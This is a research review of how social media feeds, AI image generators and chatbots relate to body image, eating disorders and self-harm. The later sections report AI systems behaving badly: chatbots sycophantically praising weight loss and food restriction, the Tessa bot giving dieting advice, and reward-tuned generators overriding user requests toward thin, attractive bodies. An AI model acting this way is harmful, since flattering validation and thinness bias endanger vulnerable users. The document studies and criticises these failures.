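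de Hesselle and Montag (2024), in *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*, asked German participants to delete their social media apps for two weeks, and analysed 86 women. Those who gave up the apps ended with a smaller gap between the body they thought they had and the one they wanted. On two other measures of body image both groups improved equally, and nobody checked whether the apps had really gone.

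These trials are the best evidence that ordinary social media use, not just viewing pictures in a laboratory, lowers body satisfaction. But the gains in satisfaction were small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Neither trial measured eating disorder symptoms.

A third trial did, but it taught women to respond differently to social media instead of telling them to use it less. In *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image*, researchers randomly assigned 157 women with raised eating disorder symptoms to four weeks of online training or a waiting list. Griffiths and colleagues cite it as a sign that brief programmes like this can reduce risk. However, only 84 women completed the study, and those who stay in a trial are often the ones it suits.

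No trial has tested whether cutting social media use prevents diagnosed eating disorders, and such a trial would have to be very large. If 1% of participants would normally develop an eating disorder within a year and cutting their use reduced this to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Feeds deliver more of this content to vulnerable people

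Studies of feeds examine who receives the content. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos from a month of TikTok records donated by 42 people with eating disorders, most of them with anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The people with eating disorders received about two and a half times as many videos about appearance or exercise as the healthy group, and more than four times as many about dieting. They also received about 44 times as many videos promoting eating disorders, though a ratio that large usually means that the comparison group saw hardly any.

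The ill participants were only slightly more likely than the others to like dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them, so their likes don't seem to explain the difference. The two groups also spent about the same amount of time on the app. In their later review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that TikTok's software responds to how long people watch, so a person who stares at a video in distress gets more like it. This is plausible, but comparing deliveries with likes is only indirect evidence for it. The study also can't show how the videos affected the people who watched them. Participants with stronger biases in their feeds had more severe symptoms, but this could be because the feed made them worse or because their illness shaped the feed.

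People who look for help can be shown the same material. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined 250 TikTok posts labelled as recovery content and judged that half contained elements that encourage eating disorders. Among 42 patients, those who received more recovery videos also received far more harmful ones, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used the app. The same paper describes research by Golbeck on Pinterest, where viewing recovery posts led the site to recommend posts that reinforce eating disorders. Software that predicts what will hold a user's attention may treat the two kinds of post much alike. Some of the 17 young people interviewed by Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* described watching a single recovery video and then receiving a stream of harmful ones.

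Companies can study this on a scale that outsiders can't, but they usually keep the results private. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes a confidential study at Meta, which owns Instagram. In the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Staff then reviewed samples of what they had seen over three months. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of this content focused on or judged bodies, or concerned disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the rest.

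The researchers wrote that they could not establish which way the causation ran, and that the unhappy teenagers might have been seeking this content out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who read the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. But a feed also responds to what people linger on, so her point doesn't settle which way the causation ran. The finding most relevant to other platforms may be that Meta's existing filters, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Most of that content didn't break the rules. Meta said that the research showed its commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 it had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers.

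Earlier research at the company, then called Facebook, is better known but provides weaker evidence. The Wall Street Journal (2021) revealed a slide reporting that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. People often shorten this to the claim that Instagram harms a third of girls, which omits the condition that they already felt bad. In a note added to its 2019 slides, Facebook said that the results rested on participants' own perceptions and could not support claims about causes. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right about the method, because a girl can report that she feels worse after scrolling but can't know how she would have felt without the app.

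### Self-harm

Most of the evidence on self-harm concerns posts about self-harm itself, so it doesn't necessarily apply to pictures of slim people in good clothes.

*Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (Arendt et al., 2019) surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. About 43% had seen self-harm content on Instagram, most of them by accident. Those who had seen it by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second. The researchers concluded that such posts can lead vulnerable people to imitate them. The order of events supports this, but the surveys were so close together that people whose distress was already growing may have been coming across more of the posts.

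*Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi et al., 2023) reviewed 15 studies. All 15 reported harmful effects, including stronger urges to self-harm, and nine also reported protective ones, such as finding support or being encouraged to recover. None established causation. The mixed effects make moderation difficult, because removing every post about self-harm would also remove some that help people.

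Research on general social media use is less informative here. Teague and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between time on social media and later self-injurious thoughts and behaviour, but the estimate was very uncertain (from 0.01 to 0.27). The correlation was not among those that held up when they kept only good-quality studies. It also doesn't account for what people were looking at.

The best-known case is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. According to LSE's *Coroner finds social media contributed to 14-year-old Molly Russell’s death* (2022), the inquest heard that she had viewed large amounts of material about self-harm, depression and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from self-harm while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content". He also found that the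 platforms' algorithms had supplied some of the material without her requesting it.

STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that Pinterest's Judson Hoffman accepted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it, while Meta's Elizabeth Lagone said that posts the family believed encouraged suicide had been safe for Molly to see. In Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, the family praised Pinterest for engaging sincerely with the inquest.

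The coroner then sent a formal report on preventing future deaths to the government and to Pinterest, Meta, Snap and Twitter (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Molly Russell*, 2022). According to LBC's *Senior coroner urges review into children's social media access* (2022), the coroner called for a review of the algorithms and for separating children's content from adults'. Britain later introduced new legal duties.

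English law forbids a coroner to decide criminal or civil liability, so the inquest could not formally hold the platforms responsible for Molly's death, although her family said it had. The coroner could examine what one person saw, and when, in far more detail than any survey. But no one can test whether Molly would have lived if she hadn't seen the posts, and a single inquest can't show how common such deaths are. It does show that a site people associate with recipes and home decoration could deliver such material to a child who was already depressed.

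### How strong the evidence is for each outcome

The evidence is strongest for body dissatisfaction. Randomised experiments support a small, brief average effect, and trials of reduced use suggest that some of it persists in daily life for at least a few weeks. The evidence for a lasting change is only moderate, because the links in longitudinal studies are very small and the trials were short and unblinded.

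There is good evidence that such images are linked to disordered eating, but limited evidence that they cause it. Several kinds of study support the link, which is more consistent for content about thinness and fitness than for time online. However, illness also leads people to this content, and few researchers have measured symptoms well enough at the start to separate this from any effect of the images. It is more likely than not that the images contribute to disordered eating in people who are already vulnerable.

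The evidence that images cause diagnosed eating disorders in previously well people is weak. No trial has tested this, and the longitudinal studies mostly measure symptoms, not diagnoses. There is better reason to worry about people who are already ill, because they receive much more of this content in the TikTok data. How far it worsens or prolongs their illness is unknown.

The evidence on posts that show or encourage self-harm is limited but worrying. There is almost no evidence on whether ordinary idealised images of bodies contribute to self-harm, because the self-harm studies did not test them.

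## What bodies do image generators produce, and do labels help?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used photographs of real people, retouched or not. Image generators depict people who don't exist, so their developers could in principle choose any mix of bodies. But a user who asks only for "a person" usually gets an image of someone thin, young and good-looking.

### Where the default body comes from

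Generators learn from enormous collections of pictures, mostly from the web, each paired with a caption or other nearby text. These pictures don't represent the population. In *Decoding Fatphobia*, Warren, Weiss and colleagues (2025) point out that mass media rarely show fat people and often portray them negatively, so a model that copies its training pictures faithfully will do the same. (They use "fat" as a neutral description.) Some developers also filter the pictures with software that scores aesthetic quality. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that this software rates pictures of some groups of people higher than others.

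Captions probably make the imbalance worse, because people tend to mention only what they find unusual. A photo of a slim woman at a bus stop will probably be captioned "woman at a bus stop", while the caption for a photo of a fat woman is more likely to mention her size. The model then learns to connect the word "woman" with slim women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) describes direct evidence of a similar pattern for race and sex. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text, applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces and tended to attach a race or a sex to the others. Body size plausibly works the same way.

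Developers then tune the generator towards pictures that people like. They ask people which of several pictures they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the answers. They can then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher with the reward model. If people prefer pictures of attractive people, the generator starts to produce more attractive people, even when users don't ask for them.

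In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real photographs in each set, which were of similar technical quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

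The reward models had the same bias. The team edited one facial feature at a time in 100 portraits and recorded how the scores changed. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the feature most closely linked to the score. Three of the five also gave lower scores to faces edited to look chubbier (correlations of −0.45 to −0.58). This is the most direct evidence that tuning favours thinness. Tuning two generators with such models made the generated faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

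This pressure can override the user's request. When prompted for an unattractive face, one generator produced faces that averaged 0.15 on a predicted attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After software optimised the pictures to score higher on a reward model, the average was 0.87.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of optimisation also sexualises pictures of people. With one popular reward model, the share of pictures that a filter classified as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Two other reward models changed pictures of Black people so much that a classifier labelled more than 80% of them as white.

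Both teams studied openly available generators, some several years old, and companies reveal little about how they tune commercial ones. The bias also looks fixable. Mannering and colleagues adjusted a reward model's scores to remove the influence of attractiveness. In pictures from one generator, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09 and barely changed the scores.

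### How rarely larger bodies appear

Sobey (2025), in *The thinness of GenAI*, examined 649 images from nine free, publicly available generators. Unless the request explicitly asked for a larger body, none of the generators showed a fat person or a disabled person. When the request did ask for a larger body, the people looked happy less often, the images contained more mistakes, and some broke the generators' own content rules. Models trained on few pictures of larger people would be expected to make more mistakes when depicting them. The sample averages about 72 images per generator, including those requested with larger bodies, so it shows that larger people are rare by default but is too small to show exactly how rare.

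Warren and colleagues asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for 100 photos for each of 40 character descriptions, such as "diligent" or "greedy". Four raters then rated the body size of everyone in the 4,000 images on a ten-point picture scale. They judged about 3% of the people to be overweight or obese, compared with 73% of American adults, and 24% to be underweight, compared with 1.6% of American adults.

None of the 2,023 people generated from the 20 flattering descriptions were overweight or obese. Larger people appeared only for unflattering words, and "gluttonous" alone accounted for about a third of them. When the request was for someone healthy, 46% of the people were underweight. This last figure matters most for lifestyle platforms, whose users often look for healthy meals and routines.

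The raters came from the research group and judged size by eye, so the share of underweight people is uncertain, but errors of judgement could hardly explain the gap between 3% and 73%. A more serious limit is that every request described someone's character, so the study didn't test a plain request for "a person". Still, few of the 40 character words relate to weight.

By default, image generators make athletes leaner and more muscular. *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) reports on 300 images of athletes and non-athletes from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Of the athletes, 98% were lean, 93% were muscular and all wore revealing clothes. In the images of women, which seem to include the athletes, every woman looked young and 87.5% were thin. When the researchers asked for "an athlete" without giving a sex,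 90% of the images showed men. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body*, the men were more often shirtless and extremely muscular.

None of the 300 images in Thibodeau and colleagues' study showed a larger body, wrinkles, baldness or a visible disability, although plenty of people who play sport have at least one of these. This is good evidence that the generated images show a narrow range of bodies. The researchers also call these standards exaggerated and probably impossible, but their figures don't establish that. Many real athletes are lean and muscular too, and the study compared generated athletes with generated non-athletes instead of photographs of athletes.

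Image generators can differ in how they depict men's and women's weight. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025) examined generated pictures of people with various diseases. For stigmatised diseases, the women were heavier than the men in pictures from Bing and Meta, but lighter in pictures from Midjourney. A company therefore can't assume that another company's audit applies to its own product.

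### Newer generators

Newer versions have replaced most of the generators in these audits. No published audit appears to cover body size in the models released in 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of faces and skin.

Balestri tested the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available in late January 2026. Each model produced 400 images for each of four neutral requests, such as "a person" and "someone". More than 96% of the people looked white. Gemini mostly showed women, and GPT mostly showed men.

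Alvero and colleagues ran a much larger study, of 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their requests specified a sex, an occupation and a racial, ethnic or national group, but did not mention looks. American adults then rated a sample of these faces, mixed with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.1, and the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough ratings averaged 0.3 to 2.1 points higher.

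Human raters saw the gap in attractiveness between Midjourney's generated faces and photographed faces grow from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. Software that estimates attractiveness showed the gap shrinking from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36. A company that relied on such software to check its progress would wrongly conclude that it had closed much of the gap. The same caution should apply to any automated measure of body size, at least until someone has compared it with human ratings.

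Users can ask for something other than the default, but the results may be unpleasant. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images with two openly available generators and had women and non-binary people who often used social media rate 1,200 of them. The raters judged 74% of the images to show someone from a younger age group. Requests for features that a language model had listed as negative, such as a wide nose, more often led to sexualised pictures. Sobey's images of larger people were also unflattering, with glum faces and drawing errors. Someone who looks for a picture of a body like their own and gets an insulting one may be worse off than if they had found nothing.

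### Effects on viewers

Many people now see generated bodies through virtual influencers, invented characters whose social media accounts look like those of real people. For Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), a reporter reviewed dozens of posts with AI-generated fitness influencers or body transformations. Virtual influencers are cheap, and the same character can advertise a drink in Brazil one day and a T-shirt in Tokyo the next. Some sell wellness products. Katy Bruchmann, who leads a laboratory on social comparison at Santa Clara University, fears a cycle in which virtual influencers copy very thin celebrities and real people then try to match the virtual influencers. This cycle is plausible but so far only a prediction.

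In the most relevant experiment, *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women viewed ten AI-generated Instagram images of female content creators. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about AI's role in making the images, but not the rest. Both groups were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards on two measures, and the fall did not differ significantly between the groups. The study appears to be by Brooke Bennett of Clemson University and colleagues, whose findings Axios describes in similar terms.

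This experiment provides only limited evidence of harm because everyone in it saw the same kind of image. Women may have rated their bodies lower the second time because the first set of questions made them think about their flaws, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. A third group looking at landscapes, or at AI-generated women of varied sizes, would have shown how much of the drop the images caused. Harm from the images is still the most likely explanation, since experiments with photographs that did include such groups usually found some harm. The comparison between informed and uninformed women is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random, though the study could have missed a small benefit from informing them.

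*Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students* (Kaplan, 2025) showed 125 women pictures of either celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes or AI-generated travel scenes, and found no significant differences in body dissatisfaction between the groups. With about 31 women in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the usual effect of idealised pictures. The thesis therefore provides almost no evidence on whether AI-generated bodies are harmless. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, describes another experiment, in which young women felt worse after seeing AI-generated ideal bodies and better after seeing varied ones. The article deserves little weight because it doesn't name the researchers or give any figures.

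Generated faces may also change how people judge others. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess job applicants whose files included a photo. Participants who had first seen very attractive AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates as less trustworthy and less employable. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had picked the most attractive generated faces, so typical ones may have a weaker effect.

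The evidence on children is more limited. López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, surveyed 302 Mexican children aged 6 to 12, all of whom used AI filters, avatars or face editing at least once a week. Children who used these tools more were less satisfied with their bodies. The correlation was −0.42, about three times as strong as the usual link between social media use and body dissatisfaction.

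There are good reasons to distrust a figure that high. The questionnaires on use and body image partly measured the same thing, because the first asked how much the children liked and identified with the generated pictures, and the second asked whether they identified with digital versions of themselves. The researchers did not record family income, total screen time, puberty or body size, any of which could affect both sets of answers. The children supposedly spent an average of 2.4 hours a day with generative AI, which suggests that this time includes ordinary use of apps such as TikTok. Children who already dislike their looks may simply use filters more. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI-altered pictures of oneself, found only eight studies.

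### Labels on retouched photographs

Few researchers who have studied labels on retouched fashion photographs would be surprised that telling women about the AI made no clear difference. The first results on such labels, however, were encouraging. In *Reality check*, Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues (2012) showed 102 women magazine fashion spreads with no label, a label with a notice that the image had been digitally altered, or a label with details of how it had been altered. Women who saw either label reported less body dissatisfaction than those who saw none, although their mood was no better. That year, Israel passed a law requiring labels on advertisements with digitally slimmed models.

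Later experiments mostly did not find this benefit. *Reducing the negative effects of media exposure on body image* (2016) used pictures of swimsuit models and a much larger sample of 1,268 women. Neither labels nor critical comments added to the pictures made the women more satisfied with their bodies.

In *Warning*, Tiggemann, Brown and colleagues (2017) tried to repeat the 2012 result with a better design. They told 320 women that the study was about how well fashion shoots worked, and gave each a folder of 14 double-page spreads. One group saw only products, such as shoes and perfume. The other four saw mostly thin models, with no label or with a small, large or very large one. The largest label took up 7% of the page, as Israeli law requires. The women who saw models became more dissatisfied with their bodies than those who saw products, and no size of label helped.

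The one hint of a benefit was among women who had strongly adopted the thin ideal as their own standard. They tended to react worse to the pictures when there was no label or a small one, but not when the label was larger. This subgroup result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, especially as other studies have found that labels can harm vulnerable women.

York University (2019) summarises a review of 15 experiments by Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills. Labels made no difference to body dissatisfaction in 11 of them, reduced it in three and increased it in one. Counting results like this is crude, because small experiments often miss real effects. But few of the experiments found a benefit, and a large experiment found no effect, so any average benefit is probably small.

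McComb and Mills also found that two kinds of label could harm women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies. One kind identified the altered body part, and the other warned that the picture could be bad for the viewer's body image or health. Tiggemann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which specifically worded labels increased dissatisfaction among women who often compared their looks with other people's. These are again subgroup findings, but several studies had similar results, and these are the women labels should protect. A platform that uses labels would do better to say only that an image is AI-generated than to name the altered body part.

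### Why knowing doesn't stop the comparison

In the experiments that Tiggemann and colleagues review, labels neither made the pictures seem less realistic nor reduced comparison, although supporters of labels assume that people won't measure themselves against something they know to be unreal. Eye-tracking studies show that people do look at such labels, so the women hadn't overlooked them. They may have learned nothing new from them, because most people already expect advertisements to be retouched. In one experiment, labels led women to compare themselves more, possibly because the words drew attention to the model's body.

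People can also want to look like a picture they know is fake. A label shows how an image was made, but it doesn't make thinness less admired. Another reason, Bennett suggested to Axios, is that a woman may know an influencer is AI-generated but still worry that other people don't and will expect her to look the same. The hiring experiment gives this worry some support, since seeing very attractive generated faces made people harsher towards real ones.

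Labels are better suited to correcting false claims about events than to making idealised bodies less appealing. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) tested them on misleading AI images that seemed to be evidence of events that had never happened. A viewer who believes the label on such an image has a reason to stop believing that the event happened. A picture of a thin woman on a beach implies no such claim. Many real women are as thin as she is, so learning that she doesn't exist hardly changes what the viewer might wish for.

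Labels could be useful when a picture of a body comes with a factual claim. If an AI-generated influencer credits a supplement for a flat stomach, a label could tell viewers that the influencer has no body for the supplement to have changed. In *Illegally beautiful*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) study retouching labels on sponsored posts partly in terms of persuasion knowledge, people's awareness that someone is trying to sell them something. A label could make shoppers more sceptical of an advertisement even if it didn't improve their body image. In *Filtering Trust*, the women who knew about the AI lost more trust in technology than the others did, so the information had some effect on what they thought.

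Labels can help only if posts carry them, and Axios found that many of the AI-generated posts it reviewed had none. Meta relies on users to declare AI content or on its own systems to detect it, and TikTok encourages creators to label it. Inconsistent labelling could even backfire if viewers come to assume that every unlabelled body is real.

Labels that software can read may be more useful than labels meant for viewers, because they let a platform change what people see. Pinterest, for example, lets users choose to see less AI content. But this control would also filter out AI-generated pictures of larger or older people, and it wouldn't remove any photographs of thin models.

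## What can a conversational assistant do that a feed of images cannot?

Most people scrolling through a feed only look at what it shows them, but someone using a generative assistant can describe their own body, ask for a picture or a diet to suit it, and keep asking until they like the answer. The assistant also replies in words, which account for much of eating disorder specialists' concern.

### Seven kinds of risk

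For their paper *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 specialists about how generative AI could make an eating disorder more likely or harder to recover from. Eleven were clinicians or academic researchers. The others were a dietitian, an activist who had been ill herself, and two people who had studied online communities for the research company Graphika.

The researchers used abductive analysis, which starts from something existing explanations don't cover and looks for a better explanation. Here, safety tests mostly covered text that openly promotes disordered eating or self-harm, while clinicians described small influences that add up. One AI safety benchmark, for example, had a category for eating disorders but left out dieting advice and negative body image. Winecoff labelled the relevant passages in the transcripts, and the two researchers grouped the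 labels into seven categories. They then showed the experts a draft and revised it.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| General diet and health advice | Advising against a doughnut for breakfast when the user has anorexia and a doughnut may be the healthiest choice |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Congratulating someone with anorexia on resisting a snack |
| Helping to hide symptoms | Helping a teenager keep an illness from their parents |
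| Creating thinspiration | An idealised account of what a celebrity eats in a day |
| Reinforcing negative beliefs and comparisons | Rating how attractive a user is |
| Too much focus on the body | A relaxation exercise that draws attention to the stomach or thighs |
| Narrow views of eating disorders | Depicting every patient as a thin, young white woman |

Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how common or serious these risks are, but their few examples from public systems show that such answers can occur. They found their first experts through their own contacts, and some of the experts knew so little about AI that the interviewers had to explain it to them. The experts drew on long experience when they described patients, but their claims about how AI affects patients are closer to informed predictions. The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than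 harm.

The last category has some direct evidence. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 drew people with anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder. At first every picture showed a young white woman. When the prompt asked the model to avoid stereotypes, the people in the pictures varied much more in age, sex, race and body shape.

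### Pictures made for one person

An image generator can give an idealised body the user's own height, hair colour, age and ethnicity. Winecoff and Klyman argue that people could often dismiss the ideals in magazines as having little to do with them, and that a picture resembling the viewer is harder to dismiss. Their argument fits Festinger's theory that people prefer to compare themselves with others who are similar, but it is still a judgement about what is likely. The closest measurements are surveys such as the one of Mexican children described earlier. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes another survey of 600 Pakistani students, in which those who saw more AI-generated content were less satisfied with their bodies. Neither survey isolates the effect of resemblance.

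The second worry is that a user can keep making the ideal thinner. Patients often lower their target weight as they lose weight, according to Winecoff and Klyman. Someone who wants a thinner ideal has to find a picture of a thinner person on a feed, but can ask an image editor to make the body in the last picture thinner, and the software doesn't require the result to be a body anyone could survive in. Clinicians have seen patients lower their targets, but the idea that generated pictures speed this up is a prediction. Erin McAweeney of Graphika said that editing pictures of already thin pop stars would increase the harm "tenfold", which is a figure of speech and not an estimate.

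Pictures of larger bodies can also serve as thinspiration. Ashley Moskovich, a psychologist at Duke University, told the researchers that some patients use them as "reverse triggers", to frighten themselves into losing weight. Earlier research, which Winecoff and Klyman cite, found that people with a history of anorexia may fixate on both very thin and very large bodies. A generator could put the user's own face on the larger body they fear. Yet in the experiments on general samples described earlier, pictures of larger bodies usually made women more satisfied with their own. A company that responded by avoiding larger bodies would therefore remove something useful to most people and worsen its generator's existing bias towards thinness.

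People could already make pictures like these with editing software and some time. In Gulf News' *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it*, Shelby Grossman of the Stanford Internet Observatory says generative AI differs in how quickly and cheaply it produces such material.

### Agreement, trust and memory

*Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence about the conversation itself from people who are ill. In the study, 26 women with eating disorders, half formally diagnosed and half self-identified, used the chatbot WellnessBot for ten days. It ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to act as a supportive mentor. It had access to earlier conversations and to a plan in which each woman had listed her goals, warning signs and ways of coping. Two researchers read the chats every day so they could step in if a reply endangered someone's life. They let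 lesser errors stand to see how the women would react, and told them about the errors in interviews afterwards.

The logs contain many replies that a specialist would not have given. When one woman said she had lost weight since the day before, the chatbot called it amazing and urged her to keep going. It praised a woman with anorexia for not eating more when she wanted to. When another woman listed what she had eaten that morning, it approved of everything "except for the cookie".

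These replies look like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or welfare. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. Researchers have measured the tendency in general use, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it worse. It could be especially harmful here because people in distress often seek confirmation of what they already believe about themselves. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), validation helps with some problems but too often accelerates eating disorders. Savannah Erwin, one of the 15 experts, explained that when a patient asks why they need to eat so much, a clinician would usually respond to the fear behind the question. A chatbot is more likely to answer the question as asked.

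Chatbots without generative AI can make this mistake too. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who was also among the 15, described an early version of a scripted chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and then praised whatever they typed. Some users named signs of their own thinness, and the chatbot praised those as well. Her team found the problem by reading the conversations and rewrote the script.

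None of the women in Choi and colleagues' study questioned the harmful replies in the chats or in the interviews, although the researchers had warned them beforehand that the chatbot could give bad advice. Several assumed that an AI trained on so much data must be reliable. One said she now depended less on Google. The researchers observed this misplaced trust directly, but in only 26 people, all of whom had volunteered to use the chatbot. Cheri Levinson, another of the experts, thinks the risk is greater in eating disorders because patients often think in all-or-nothing terms and find it hard to question advice that seems authoritative.

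Not everyone trusts chatbots this much. Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* quotes Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, who finds that the young people she works with know the limits of chatbots and often check other sources. These young people may differ from women who are already ill and looking for help, so both observations could be right.

An assistant that remembers a user's illness can keep bringing it up. When one of the women mentioned that she was tired, WellnessBot reminded her that she tended to binge when tired. When another was upset because her mother had criticised her for giving money to charity, it asked whether she had had any symptoms that day, though she hadn't. The researchers had designed the chatbot to watch for warning signs, and some women found such reminders useful. But an assistant with the same kind of memory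 and no clinical purpose could just as easily keep returning to a user's diet. The TikTok studies showed that feeds also learn from past behaviour, but a feed can't mention last week's diet in a reply about something else.

It is unknown whether this makes anyone more ill over months. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) simulated long conversations with users whose anorexia worsens, because tests of single answers miss anything that builds up over a conversation. Since the users were invented and a language model graded the replies, the study can show how models respond but not what happens to people.

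Some chatbots are designed to promote eating disorders. On services where users create characters for others to talk to, people have made weight-loss and eating disorder "coaches", according to 2024 news reports cited by Winecoff and Klyman. These characters can ask how a user's day went or express disappointment, which a board of thinspiration can't. Winecoff and Klyman expect them to be more compelling than the dieting apps that some patients already use for encouragement. The news reports show that these bots exist, but not how many people use them or what happens to those who do.

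### Tessa

The best-known failure involved Tessa, a chatbot that specialists had built with great care. Fitzsimmons-Craft led the team that developed it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Tessa could give only answers the team had written in advance, because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. In a randomised trial, Tessa reduced young women's concerns about their weight and shape. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes what appears to be the same trial, which lasted six months, and reports that women who used the chatbot were also less likely to develop an eating disorder than those who didn't.

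Cass, the company that ran Tessa for the charity NEDA, upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a feature that could generate new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The following spring, NEDA told its volunteers that it was closing its helpline, which had operated for more than 20 years, and would expand its use of Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*.

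In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had been ill since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa gave her weight-loss advice much like the advice she had received on a commercial diet at the age of ten. She sent the charity screenshots, and it took Tessa offline within a day, on 30 May. (Maxwell was later one of Winecoff and Klyman's 15 experts, so the study's panel included both a builder of Tessa and the person who exposed its failure.)

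NEDA and Cass still disagreed about who was responsible. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about the feature and that it would never have agreed to it.

Generative AI may not explain all of Tessa's bad advice. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa was labelling snacks as healthy or unhealthy. Rauws said this text came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written it. The weight-loss advice is easier to explain. Harvard Chan School's *Artificial intelligence tools offer harmful advice on eating disorders* (2023) quotes the researcher Amanda Raffoul, who points out that models learn from text across the whole internet, where contempt for fatness is common.

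The favourable trial had tested the scripted version, so its results did not show that the version Maxwell used was safe. General-purpose assistants have this problem more often because their makers keep replacing the underlying models, and a safety test of an earlier version may reveal little about the current one.

### Help for people who avoid clinics

Most people with eating disorders never receive treatment. Shame is one reason, along with cost and a shortage of trained clinicians. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and doesn't look shocked. The women in Choi and colleagues' study valued this. One said that with a human counsellor she had to watch how she put things, whereas with the chatbot she didn't have to consider anyone's feelings. Another preferred it to online support groups because there was nobody in the conversation to compare herself with, which is a real advantage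 over a feed. (It didn't banish the ideal entirely. A third woman, asked how she imagined WellnessBot, described a teacher who was naturally thin and in control of her eating.)

Winecoff and Klyman's experts fear that the privacy of chatbot conversations will also help young people hide an illness from parents who might otherwise notice it. But in the field study, the chatbot also encouraged people to turn to their families. It suggested that a woman with anorexia talk to her husband, who then offered to help and began looking into hospitals. The conversations are also less private than they feel, since the company running the model usually receives them.

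Twenty of the 25 women who answered the question rated WellnessBot helpful or very helpful for their recovery. Their answers to a questionnaire about how they saw their illness, including how much it concerned them, also improved. Linardon describes this as a reduction in symptoms, but someone with anorexia who has become less concerned about it isn't necessarily better, and may be less likely to see a doctor. The study also had no control group, and the same women had missed the chatbot's mistakes.

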